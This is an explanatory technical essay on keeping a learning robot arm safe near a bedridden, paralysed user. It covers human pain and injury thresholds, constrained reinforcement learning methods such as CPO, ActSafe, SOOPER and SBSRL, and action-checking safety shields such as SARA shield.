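The proposed limits for the jaw muscle are 40 newtons of pinching, roughly the weight of a 4 kg object, and 70 newtons of impact. Both are set at the 75th percentile of a group's pain thresholds, so about three quarters of people would already feel pain at the limit. By the same statistical model, half of people would feel pain at 24 newtons of pinching.

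The argument for using pain in this way is that early findings cited by Behrens and colleagues suggest bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force at which pain begins. A brief, blunt contact at the limit would therefore probably do no lasting harm to someone with ordinary skin and bones, whether or not she felt it.

These volunteers, however, differ from the user in important ways. All were of working age, and doctors excluded anyone whose health might cause complications or bias the results. For the pendulum study of the 37 men, aged 19 to 32, Han and colleagues turned away people with sensory anomalies or diseases of the nerves, muscles or skeleton. An earlier study by Han, Park and colleagues, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), tested slow pressure at 29 places on the body in 40 healthy men.

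For someone without sensation, a pain limit only roughly indicates when tissue damage might start, because the tests used to set it ended when the subject signalled pain, and she can't give that signal. In people with a spinal cord injury at chest level or higher, a painful stimulus that they cannot feel, even a toe pinched under a blanket, may also set off a sudden and dangerous rise in blood pressure, called autonomic dysreflexia.

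Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, found a lack of clear recommendations for testing the safety of robots that touch patients, and suggested learning from factories, where more good practice exists. Borrowing the test methods is sensible, but borrowing the limits too would apply values measured on healthy adults to people who were deliberately excluded from those measurements.

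### Skin, bones, spasms and breathing

The drop tests suggest how much the skin itself affects injury. Kirschner and colleagues included chicken drumsticks to show the range of skin damage that might occur in people. The pointed impactor cut chicken skin at about 78 newtons and pig skin at about 496, although the pig results varied widely. Chicken skin is 0.6 to 1.5 mm thick, pig skin 1 to 6 mm, and the skin on the back of a human hand about 2.3 mm. Skin thinned by age or medication may be considerably closer to chicken skin than the standard limit, which is based on pig skin, allows for.

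Forces far too small to cut skin can also injure it. Sustained pressure squeezes the blood out of tissue, which can die within hours and leave a pressure ulcer. Able-bodied people shift their weight before this happens, usually without noticing, and caregivers turn those who can't. *Quantification of Comfort for the Development of Binding Parts*, a study of how a robot's supports press on the body, cites a trial of a wearable walking robot in which at least five of ten people with spinal cord injuries developed skin abnormalities. Such robots strap onto the body and rub with every step, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk from a bedside arm, but the trial does show how vulnerable skin is to contact that isn't a collision.

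The pinching tests provide very little evidence about the danger of prolonged pressure, because the rod sprang back as soon as the volunteer felt pain. An arm resting on the user's shin at 20 newtons would satisfy the pinching limits but could still injure her if it stayed there all night, so a force limit for her also needs a time limit.

Bones thin out in paralysed limbs, especially the legs, and may break during something as ordinary as a transfer from bed to wheelchair. The safety margin in the standard figures could be quite small for these limbs. Behrens and colleagues propose an impact limit of 370 newtons for the joint nearest the fingertip. Kirschner and colleagues cite tests in which car windows clamped fingers from human cadavers. Fractures mostly began between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons, but in outlying cases they began at as little as 291. This figure isn't directly comparable with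 the proposed limit, because a window squeezes for longer than a passing arm, but the two are close enough to make the limit doubtful for a person with brittle bones.

Many people with spinal cord injuries have spasms that make their limbs jerk or stiffen involuntarily. These spasms undermine another assumption, made by Thumm and colleagues, that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact with the robot. If the arm approaches at a careful 0.10 m/s and the user's hand jerks toward it at 0.5 m/s, the relative speed is 0.6 m/s and the energy of the collision is 36 times what it would be if her hand had stayed still.

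According to *Overview of the role of robots in upper limb disabilities rehabilitation*, a rehabilitation robot should stop automatically when the patient has a spasm, so that it does not strain the muscle. If the robot isn't strapped to the patient, stopping removes only the arm's contribution to the speed of a collision, because the spasm can still drive her limb into it. Keeping a gap between the arm and her limbs would help more, though this is hard for a robot that feeds her or wipes her face.

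These studies offer the least information about the neck. The physicians advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscles because a blow there might disturb nerves that control essential functions. The proposed neck limits, 70 newtons for pinching and 110 for impact, are estimates scaled up from measurements at the temple. The tested sites also exclude the eyes, nose and lips, where a feeding robot works.

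Some people with high spinal injuries or advanced ALS breathe with a ventilator, which is connected by a hose to a mask or to a tube in the front of the neck. If the robot's arm catches the hose and pulls it loose, the force on the user's skin may be trivial, but she can't reconnect it and may not be able to call out. Thresholds for pain and skin injury don't address this danger.

### Accidents without a hard contact

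A slow, light robot can also cause serious harm in ways that don't involve a hose. The cup it carries may be a bigger hazard than its arm. Water at 60 °C can burn skin badly in about five seconds. If hot tea spills in the user's lap, she can't jump up and pull the wet cloth away from her skin, so she stays in it until help comes. If she has no feeling there, she might not know she needs help. The robot can cause this injury by tilting its wrist at a speed well within every limit in the table.

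Limits on the arm also do not apply to falling objects. A 300 g mug that falls 30 cm lands with about 0.88 J, eight times the blunt-impact limit for the face. A fall of less than 4 cm is enough to reach that limit. Limiting the gripper's force reduces one hazard but may make the robot more likely to drop things. Practicing with a light, empty plastic cup would remove most of the burn and impact hazard, but the robot would learn less about carrying a full cup.

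The danger from a utensil depends partly on contact energy, but the right energy limit depends on what the gripper is holding. At the same speed, an arm may be safe with a spoon and unsafe with a fork. Kirschner and colleagues warn that injury depends on how concentrated the energy is, so their thresholds apply only to tools with a comparable contact surface. A robot that mistakes a knife for a spoon during self-practice would apply the wrong limit.

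Fear is harder to quantify. The user may watch an arm try an unfamiliar path toward her face and be unable to turn away or know where it will stop. Behrens and colleagues gave their volunteers sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before each blow. These volunteers had agreed to every test and could end it. A person lying beside a practising robot sees and hears its repeated attempts, and a fright may bring on a spasm. Slower movements and advance warning would probably help, but researchers would have to ask users how much they can tolerate, because pain thresholds and tests on pig tissue do not measure fear.

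## Constrained reinforcement learning: limiting harm while the policy changes

The simplest way to make a learning robot arm gentler is to subtract points for hitting someone, but then the designer has to decide how many. Suppose a delivered cup adds 1 point and a hard contact subtracts 5. Training will then favor a riskier path whenever it brings more than five extra deliveries for each extra contact. Constrained reinforcement learning instead leaves harm out of the score and sets a separate limit on it.

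Its usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward $r_t$, the designer defines a cost $c_t$ for every step. In the running case, $c_t$ could be 1 when the arm hits the woman in the bed harder than the energy limit for that part of her body, and 0 otherwise. For attempts of $T$ steps, the learner looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = E[\,c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{T-1}\,] \le d$$

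where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out that this separation prevents a learner from earning a high score through harmful behaviour. RECAP and FIND have no such second account. But a cost includes only the harm that the robot's sensors detect.

### Why the Lagrangian method permits violations

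The classic way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which brings the penalty back but adjusts its size automatically. The learner maximises

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

and after each batch of attempts the program updates the penalty weight $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the average cost in the latest batch and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises while the average cost exceeds the limit, which penalizes harm more heavily, and falls when the average cost is below the limit.

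Suppose the arm in the running case updates its policy after every ten attempts, with a limit of 0.01 hard contacts per attempt. A batch with one hard contact has an average cost of 0.1, so the weight $\lambda$ rises by $0.09\eta$. A batch with none lowers it by $0.01\eta$. Nine batches without a hard contact therefore offset one batch with a contact, and $\lambda$ holds steady when the arm hits her about once in 100 attempts.

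If $\lambda$ starts at zero, harm at first has no effect on learning, and $\lambda$ can rise only after the arm has hit her. Even a policy that hits her in 5% of attempts gets through about 60% of ten-attempt batches without a contact, so $\lambda$ may stay at zero for a while. Starting with a large $\lambda$ only postpones the problem, because $\lambda$ shrinks with every clean batch until risky short cuts become worthwhile, unless the best-scoring policy happens to avoid her anyway.

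Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms for constrained problems "ensure safety only at convergence". This is acceptable in a simulator, where only the final policy matters. Wendl and colleagues nevertheless describe the Lagrangian approach, which they call "primal-dual", as one practitioners would typically use to fine-tune a policy from simulation.

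### Smaller updates

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, a method that tries to keep the policy within the limit at every update. It uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of nearby policies, then picks the best one that it predicts will satisfy the limit. A nearby policy is one that chooses similar actions to the current policy on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The predictions are fairly reliable only for small changes, so considering only nearby policies also bounds how badly one update can go wrong. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) summarises CPO's contribution as this bound.

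Policy updates with a full mathematical guarantee take steps too small to be practical, so Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) takes larger steps and satisfies the safety constraint only approximately. Later methods also fall short of a full guarantee. C-TRPO (2025) builds the constraint into its definition of a nearby policy, but as *CSPO* (2026) explains, it still needs a recovery step for when the current policy is already unsafe. For a robot arm beside a bed, that step would begin only after the policy had become dangerous. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) presents a method that limits the cost in individual states instead of the average over an attempt, which is closer to what a person beside a robot would want. The paper warns that approximation errors can still make an update break the limit, so the algorithm checks each update and shortens the step if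 necessary.

Researchers have mostly compared these methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019. In these tasks, robots must reach goals while avoiding obstacles. Safety Gym made it easy to count violations during training, and researchers still use it to test newer methods. However, its obstacles are not people, and its simulator can restart after any accident.

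### What a limit on the average allows

A limit of 0.01 hard contacts per attempt allows an expected six over 600 practice attempts. If each attempt carries an independent 1% chance, the arm will probably hit her between two and eleven times, and the chance of no hard contact is about 0.2%. This could happen even if the learner obeyed the constraint throughout practice. In ordinary use, at 20 requests a day, the same limit would allow an average of one hard contact every five days.

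An average can also hide the conditions in which harm occurs. The arm might never hit her when the bed is flat but hit her in 10% of attempts when the backrest is raised. If the backrest is raised in one attempt in ten, the average is still 0.01.

The obvious response is a much lower limit, but the household would have trouble checking whether the robot met it. If the true contact rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no contact in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that $n$ clean attempts leave plausible at 95% confidence:

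$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if the robot completes all 600 practice attempts without a hard contact, the true rate of hard contacts could still be as high as about 0.5%, or three in the next 600 attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without one, or 1,000 hours of movement at two minutes per attempt.

This calculation holds only for a fixed policy. If the robot updates its policy every ten attempts, ten clean attempts with the latest version show only that its rate is below about 26%. Earlier attempts are evidence about the latest version only to the extent that it behaves like earlier versions.

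Setting the limit to zero does not work either, at least in the theories described below. They require the cost of the starting policy, or of the best policy, to be below the limit, so that the learner has room to try something slightly different. Costs can't be negative, so no policy can meet this requirement when the limit is zero.

It might be better to limit near misses as well. Suppose the arm counts every uninvited entry into a 10 cm zone around her body, and one entry in 100 leads to a hard contact. A limit of 0.01 entries per attempt would then mean an expected 0.06 hard contacts in 600 attempts, and about 300 attempts without an entry would be enough to confirm that a fixed policy meets the limit. Someone would have to measure the ratio of entries to contacts, which could change as the policy changes. The robot would also need a different rule for the last few centimetres to her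 mouth, where the danger is greatest.

### Starting from behaviour known to be safe

Other methods aim to stay within the limit throughout learning by starting with behaviour known to be safe and extending it a little at a time. SafeOpt, from 2015, established the basic idea for a robot with a few adjustable settings.

It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from a few measurements and attaches a margin of error, which widens with distance from the measurements. For a setting $x$, let $\mu(x)$ be the predicted harm and $\sigma(x)$ the uncertainty. The robot may try $x$ only if

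$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) \le q_{\max}$$

where $q_{\max}$ is the highest acceptable harm and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution.

Suppose an engineer uses a padded dummy to find out how fast the arm can move without a peak force above 40 newtons. At 0.05 m/s, the measured force is 12 newtons. The model predicts 19 newtons at 0.08 m/s, with an uncertainty of 5. If $\beta$ is 2, the cautious estimate is 19 + 2 × 5 = 29 newtons, so the arm may try that speed. At 0.15 m/s, the prediction is 36 newtons with an uncertainty of 12, and the cautious estimate of 60 is too high to allow a test. Tests at intermediate speeds might reduce that uncertainty to 1.5. If the prediction stayed at 36, the cautious estimate would fall to 39 and the arm could try 0.15 m/s. It would have reached this speed without exceeding the force limit along the way, provided that force varies smoothly with speed.

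This works well for policies with only a few parameters, but *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) states that such methods are hard to extend to policies with more. The neural networks that control home robots may have billions of parameters.

In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a problem closer to housework. They had a Franka arm with a spatula push its way across a table between Pringles cans that looked identical but contained different amounts of rock and foam. They measured harm mainly by how far a can tipped. The arm learned how each can responded to a push, avoided those that tipped too easily and found a way through the others. In both layouts tested, it reached the far side without tipping a can beyond the limit, while a comparison program that went straight for the goal knocked cans over.

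Two layouts are enough for a demonstration but too few to measure reliability. Shinde and colleagues ran 55 simulated trials with random objects. A comparison method that ignored the randomness of contact violated the limit in 50.9% of them. Their method violated it in two trials (3.64%) and reached the goal in 81.8%. When they made it assume more randomness, violations fell to zero, but the success rate also fell, to 76.4%.

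If the arm gets stuck, the program gradually lowers $\beta$, to a minimum of 1.45. At that value, a movement that only just passes the test has about a 7% chance of exceeding the harm limit, even if the model is exactly right. Lowering $\beta$ may be sensible when the arm is working its way past crisps, but a robot beside a person should stop and ask for help when it runs out of safe options.

### ActSafe: testing policies against a model

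ActSafe applies the idea to whole policies. Its learner builds a model of how the robot and its surroundings respond to actions,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t$$

where $f$ is unknown at first and $w_t$ is random noise. Many versions of $f$ fit the data collected so far. A policy counts as safe only if its expected cost stays below $d$ in the worst of them. The robot begins by running the safe policies whose results are most uncertain, which narrows the range of plausible models and allows more policies to pass. After a set number of attempts it switches to maximising reward.

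As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every attempt. The designer chooses $\delta$. If it is 0.05 and a company installs 1,000 robots, the guarantee may fail in as many as 50 homes. The proof also assumes that the robot starts with at least one safe policy, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that small changes in state or action have correspondingly small effects.

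In simulations of a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, the method incurred no cost during ten exploratory attempts. A version that used its average prediction instead of the worst plausible one broke the limit. The method's caution also lowered its final reward.

In the experiments with camera images, As and colleagues first let each method collect 200,000 steps of data without a penalty for harm, because they consider it impractical to keep an untrained neural network safe without prior knowledge. At RECAP's 50 commands a second, that is about 67 minutes of movement. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the limits in Safety Gym much less than its competitors, including CPO. A company could run a similar warm-up with a dummy in the bed, but not with the user there.

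The first phase would be a poor fit for her room in any case, because the arm would spend it seeking out movements with uncertain results, whether or not they helped it fetch a cup.

### SOOPER: falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, lets the robot learn the task from the start. It requires a cautious policy that works safely but not especially well, perhaps from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the program estimates the cost of the whole attempt if the robot takes that action and then follows the cautious policy:

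$$\Phi_t = \underbrace{\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k}_{\text{cost so far}} + \gamma^t\,\hat{Q}_c(s_t, a_t)$$

The term $\hat{Q}_c$ includes a penalty for uncertainty. If $\Phi_t$ is below $d$, the robot carries out the new action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the attempt has involved no contact so far. If gripping the cup by its handle has an estimated cost of 0.004, plus 0.003 for uncertainty, the arm may try it. A short cut across the user's lap might have the same estimated cost but an extra 0.02 for uncertainty, so the arm would take its usual route. If later data from similar movements reduced the amount added for uncertainty to 0.005, the arm could take the short cut. A hard contact would use up the whole limit and leave the cautious policy in control until the end of the attempt. The next attempt would start with the full limit again.

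The learner also practises in its own model of the world, where it can try dangerous movements without consequences. An imagined attempt ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and earns only a conservative estimate of what that policy would have achieved. This encourages the learner to find better behaviour that doesn't trigger the takeover.

Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every attempt, again with high probability and under similar assumptions about noise and smoothness. However, their limit applies to a discounted cost, in which later harm counts for less. If a two-minute attempt has 1,200 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.999, a contact at the end, when the straw is nearest the user's mouth, counts as only 0.3 of a contact. ActSafe gives every step equal weight, which seems more appropriate here.

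### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning: several models must agree

Finding the worst plausible model exactly is usually too hard. In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues proposed sampling-based safe reinforcement learning (SBSRL), which draws a limited number $M$ of plausible models at random and requires the policy to satisfy a slightly stricter limit in every one.

At least one of the sampled models has to be close to reality. If each has a probability $p$ of being close, all $M$ will miss with probability $(1-p)^M$, so keeping that below $\delta$ requires

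$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000 and $\delta$ at 0.05, the formula gives about 3,000 models. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. Five would satisfy the formula only if each had about a 45% chance of being close. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover the neural-network version, although five models were enough to stay within the limit in their tests.

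In SBSRL, the robot pursues reward as long as its attempts are expected to reduce uncertainty by a minimum amount. If they aren't, it must choose a more informative policy that still satisfies the limit. When no such policy exists, deliberate exploration ends. This built-in stopping point makes the method attractive for a home.

The physical tests of these methods were small.

| Method | Needed at the start | Physical test | Result |
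|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | A region where the arm can always move safely | Franka arm and weighted cans, two layouts | Reached the goal both times within the tipping limit |
| ActSafe | At least one safe policy | None in the main experiments | Not applicable |
| SOOPER | A cautious policy, here from a simulator | Remote-controlled race car avoiding three tyres, five runs | About twice the reward of the cautious policy, within the cost limit |
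| SBSRL | 25,000 steps recorded with a safe policy | Similar race car task, three runs of 75 attempts | Higher reward than the starting policy, within the cost limit |

These results show that a learner can improve on physical hardware while keeping a measured cost below a limit. The car is a demanding test in some ways because it takes 60 commands a second and both its steering and its position measurements lag. SBSRL's 25,000 recorded steps cover only about seven minutes of driving, so the preparation need not take long. In the same test, a version that relied on the average prediction incurred higher costs, so the caution appears to have reduced them.

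But SBSRL limited the total kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and Vignola and colleagues set the limit high enough to permit minor contacts. Under such a limit, one heavy blow counts the same as many light touches with the same total energy. To protect a person, the designer would at least have to check each contact against the limit for the body part it hits.

### What would have to be true in a bedroom

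**The cost signal must register harm to her.** A motion-capture system tracked the race car and calculated each collision. The arm beside the bed might detect contact through its motors, but a tray and a hand can produce the same resistance. If the sensors miss one hard contact in five, a measured rate of 0.01 per attempt means a true rate of 0.0125, or 7.5 expected contacts in 600 attempts instead of six. If they detect only one in five, the expected number is 30. They might not detect other kinds of harm at all, such as a loosened ventilator hose or steady pressure on a leg without sensation.

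A robot can learn to predict costs, as SOOPER and SBSRL do in practice, but it needs examples. It would have to get these from dummies, simulations or records of other robots' accidents, since the purpose is to avoid collecting them from the resident.

**The starting policy must already be safe.** This is plausible for a product that a company has tested for months. Showing that a fixed policy stays below 0.01 hard contacts per attempt takes about 300 attempts without a hard contact, or ten hours of testing with a dummy. A limit of 0.001 takes about 100 hours. The difficulty is that the tests have to resemble her room, including the tilt of her bed and the way she lies in it.

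SOOPER's cautious policy has to cope with every state in which the learner might hand over control, including when the robot is halfway across the resident's lap with a full cup. Testing that policy only from its usual starting position would show little about how well it recovers from those states.

The model must account for blankets, spasms and visitors. Seven numbers describe the race car's state, or 45 once the program adds recent measurements to compensate for delays, but no short list of numbers describes a blanket. A blanket can also hide a hand, so two scenes may look identical to the camera even though the same arm movement is harmless in one and injures someone in the other.

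Spasms don't fit the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. If her hand normally shifts by about 1 cm between steps, a bell curve makes a 10 cm jerk practically impossible, but she might have several a day. According to As, Wendl, Vignola and their colleagues, their proofs extend to some other kinds of noise, but these still make extreme movements very rare. The noise is also assumed to be independent from one step to the next, whereas a spasm lasts many steps and the robot's touch may set it off. Shinde and colleagues go further and assume that objects move only when the robot pushes them.

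Contact causes a related problem. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the equations of motion change abruptly when a robot goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking or sliding, and that a single smooth mathematical test of safety often stops being valid at these transitions. The proofs behind ActSafe and SOOPER also depend on smoothness, but a gripper's effects change sharply between being 1 mm from a person's cheek and pressing into it.

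The proofs assume that the robot is learning one fixed $f$, but a visitor changes the system. A grandchild who leans over the bed, for example, adds a moving body that $f$ never included. Ideally the sampled models' predictions would then differ, and the arm would fall back on its cautious policy. But five networks trained on the same recordings, none of which contains a child, may all make the same wrong prediction.

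The proofs also treat attempts as separate, with a reset between them. A caregiver can put the cup back on the table, but a bruise or a fright from one attempt carries over to the next. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list learning without resets as future work.

Designers could widen the model's uncertainty to allow for sudden movements anywhere near her. The arm would then reject most new movements close to her body and keep using the cautious policy there, so it would learn very little about the part of the task where she is most at risk.

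## Shields that check each action before it is carried out

In constrained reinforcement learning, the same training teaches the policy both to do its task and to act safely, so an arm that has learned little about its task may also have learned little about avoiding the user. A shield is a program separate from the learner that checks each action before the arm carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. It applies the same check even when the policy is half-trained or trying something new.

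Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the test as a function of the state $s$ and the proposed action $a$:

$$\varphi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the program can verify that the action is safe}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The shield must never accept a dangerous action, even if this means rejecting some harmless ones. It must also account for what could happen after the action. A gripper moving fast 2 cm from somebody's cheek has not hit anyone yet, but no command can stop it in time. An action therefore counts as safe only if the robot will still have at least one safe action available afterwards.

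Verifying that an action is safe requires a model of the robot and its surroundings that covers every disturbance and measurement error relevant to safety. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with such a model. Without one, a designer has to use methods that sometimes miss an unsafe action.

### Masking, replacement and projection

A shield can keep the learner from choosing unsafe actions (masking), swap an unsafe action for a safe one (replacement), or alter an unsafe action just enough to make it safe (projection).

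The feeding arm with seven fixed ways of spearing food has, in effect, a mask that its designers set by hand. Masking is harder for an arm that can move in any direction, because the program must work out every safe movement at each step. A replacement shield needs to check only the action that the policy proposes. If that action fails the check, the arm carries out a fallback, usually braking. Some replacement shields pick a random safe action instead, which seems unwise near a person's face.

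Projection finds the safe command $u'$ closest to the proposed command $u$:

$$\min_{u'}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u'-u\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u') \ge -\kappa\,h(x)$$

The condition on the right is a control barrier condition, one of several ways to define which commands are safe. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive in safe states $x$ and negative in unsafe ones. The condition lets $h$ shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so $h$ never becomes negative. The constant $\kappa$ sets how fast $h$ may shrink.

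Suppose $h$ is the distance between the gripper and the user's face, minus a 10 cm margin, and $\kappa$ is 1 per second. When the gripper is 30 cm away, $h$ is 0.20 m and the arm may approach at up to 0.20 m/s. At 15 cm, it may approach at only 0.05 m/s. If the policy commands 0.30 m/s toward the user and 0.10 m/s sideways from 30 cm away, projection reduces the approach speed to 0.20 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

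This example assumes her head stays still. If a spasm could drive her head toward the gripper at 0.5 m/s, the same condition would require the arm to already be backing away at 0.3 m/s. A barrier's guarantee also depends on a proof that a permitted command always exists, and Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *X-Safe* that hand-designed and learned barrier functions for robot arms often lack this proof. Barriers can also be based on quantities other than distance, such as kinetic energy in *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

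### What the learner learns behind a shield

Projection can remove useful information from the training signal. In the example, the shield changes commands of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.50 m/s toward the face to 0.20 m/s. All three earn the same reward, which doesn't reflect that one was nearly acceptable and another far too fast. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and compares two ways of training with a projection shield. One treats the shield as part of the robot's surroundings, so the critic has to learn the shield's effects from data. The other builds the shield into the policy, and the training program calculates how changes to the policy affect the corrected command. In the direction that the shield blocks, the calculated effect is zero, so learning stalls in that direction.

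Aliasing did more damage when the shield was part of the policy than when it was separate. A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and corrected commands helps in both arrangements. With suitable remedies, the shield built into the policy could match or beat the separate one.

Replacement seems to discard even more information. If the policy proposes a shortcut over the user's lap and the arm brakes instead, the learner receives data showing that the proposal achieved nothing, but not why. Even so, replacement performed best on average when Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches across five learning algorithms. Their tests involved balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, so the results are a weak guide to how a large network would learn housework. Subtracting some reward each time the shield intervened also improved training in those tests.

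A policy that learns behind a shield may never become safe itself. When the shield is treated as part of the robot's environment, Markgraf and colleagues describe the result as learning an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment. For example, a policy that keeps moving the arm toward the user's lap loses little reward if the shield always stops the arm. The shield then has to stay on after practice ends, and a company that copies the improved policy to other homes must make sure each one runs an equally good shield.

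### The Thumm and Althoff shield, cycle by cycle

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed a replacement shield for a six-jointed arm at a desk where a person is also working. The policy chooses new target positions for the joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds, so it can check a movement about 50 times before the policy's next decision. One cycle works as follows:

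1. The shield plans the next 4 milliseconds of the movement that the policy wants. It then appends a braking movement that brings the arm to a full stop along the same path.
2. It computes all the space that the arm could sweep through before it has stopped. To make this fast, it encloses each segment of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends.
3. It computes all the space that the person could occupy during the same time. It starts from the measured positions of the person's joints and assumes that none of them moves faster than 2 m/s, in any direction.
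4. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm carries out the 4-millisecond step. Otherwise it carries out the last braking movement that passed the check.

The guarantee follows by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Every step it takes comes with a braking movement that the shield has already verified, so it always has a safe way to stop, whatever target the policy chooses next. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy works or how much it changed overnight.

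The distance this requires depends mainly on how long the robot arm takes to stop. With the braking limits that Thumm and Althoff used, a joint turning at the maximum speed of 2 radians per second takes a little over 0.2 seconds to stop. A person's hand moving at 2 m/s covers about 45 cm in that time. A slower arm stops sooner, so it may come closer.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a recording of a person walking up to a table and working with a wrench. The learner had a dangerous collision in about 20% of its 6,000 training attempts without the shield, and in none with it. By the end of training, both versions reached their targets about 65% of the time, although the unshielded one learned slightly faster.

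In a second experiment, the person blocked the shortest path. The unshielded learner hit the person in nearly every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter of attempts after that. It never learned to go around, because each collision ended the attempt and it rarely got far enough to discover a better route. The shielded learner did find a better route, so in this case the shield made learning possible as well as safer. This weakens the objection that safeguards only slow learning.

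However, about 10% of the shielded attempts in the first experiment ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the target.

### Permitting light contact

A shield that rules out every contact with a moving arm also rules out wiping somebody's face. SARA shield, the later system by Thumm and colleagues, keeps the braking cycle but lets the arm touch people gently. For every segment of the arm, every body part in its model and every moment until the arm stops, at least one of these conditions must hold:

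- The segment cannot reach the body part.
- The contact would be unconstrained, and the segment's energy is below the limit for that kind of contact.
- The contact might be constrained, and the energy is below the limit for a trapped body part.

If all three fail at any moment, the shield rejects the whole movement, and the arm uses the last movement that passed. When two body parts touch, the shield also checks them as a single thicker part, using the lower of their two clamping limits. This would help someone whose hands often rest on her chest or lap.

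Thumm and colleagues tested how much work an arm could still do under different safety rules. They used their 30 three-minute recordings of six people working beside a stationary robot, simulated an arm moving back and forth over the same table, and compared its progress under each rule with that of an arm with no safety rule.

| Rule | Share of the unshielded arm's progress |
|---|---|
| Stop if any body part is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
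| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment (dynamic stopping) | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as constrained | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The results were similar on a real arm with people working beside it, at 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for dynamic stopping. But the arm followed a fixed pick-and-place route in both tests, so these percentages don't show how much a learning robot would achieve with the shield.

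Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm into a force gauge, five times for each combination of five body parts and four tool shapes. None of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. They also ran 145 collisions with a pendulum, and the pendulum's energy stayed below the limit every time. They gave the shield the body part's position in all these tests, so the results show that the arm stays within the energy limits, but not that the shield can locate a person.

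The pendulum result is slightly less conclusive than the force readings. At the higher settings, the pendulum received much less energy than the limit allowed. Thumm and colleagues suggest that the collision may not have been perfectly elastic, in which case the arm carried more energy than the pendulum's swing indicates.

### When the person cannot leave

The 6.8% figure for the fixed stop zone depends on people sometimes being far enough away. The woman in the running case lies within reach of the arm all day, so with a stop zone of 1.17 m the arm would never move. Dynamic stopping would let it work elsewhere in the room and perhaps over the edge of the bed. But according to Thumm and colleagues, such shields let a robot get no closer to a person than about 20 cm, which is too far away to bring a straw to her mouth.

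In the live test, the arm with dynamic stopping sometimes halted until the person cleared the area. A user who cannot do this would have to wait for a caregiver.

If the backrest rises and brings her cheek within 1 cm of a stopped gripper, the arm might not even be able to retreat. The shortest movement the Thumm and Althoff shield can check, one step forward and one to brake, takes 8 milliseconds. A cheek moving at 2 m/s could travel 1.6 cm in that time, so the shield would reject every movement, including one directly away from her. SARA shield should handle this better because it would allow a retreat slow enough to meet the energy limit.

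Both shields also treat a full stop as safe indefinitely. This is reasonable for someone who can step back, but if the arm stops with its forearm across the user's chest, it keeps pressing. Thumm and colleagues limit only the initial impact and leave sustained force to a separate program. The simple program in their tests responded to a force sensor at the gripper, so it might not detect pressure from the forearm. For this user, the fallback should end with the arm clear of her body, and the shield should verify that whole movement before allowing the arm to approach.

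The shield could let the arm work closer to her because her movement is limited. SARA shield allows for any body part approaching at up to 1.6 m/s. If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, it must stay 32 cm from her hand unless it is moving slowly enough that the shield permits contact. If her hand could never exceed 0.2 m/s, 4 cm would be enough, and the arm would have far more room to practise.

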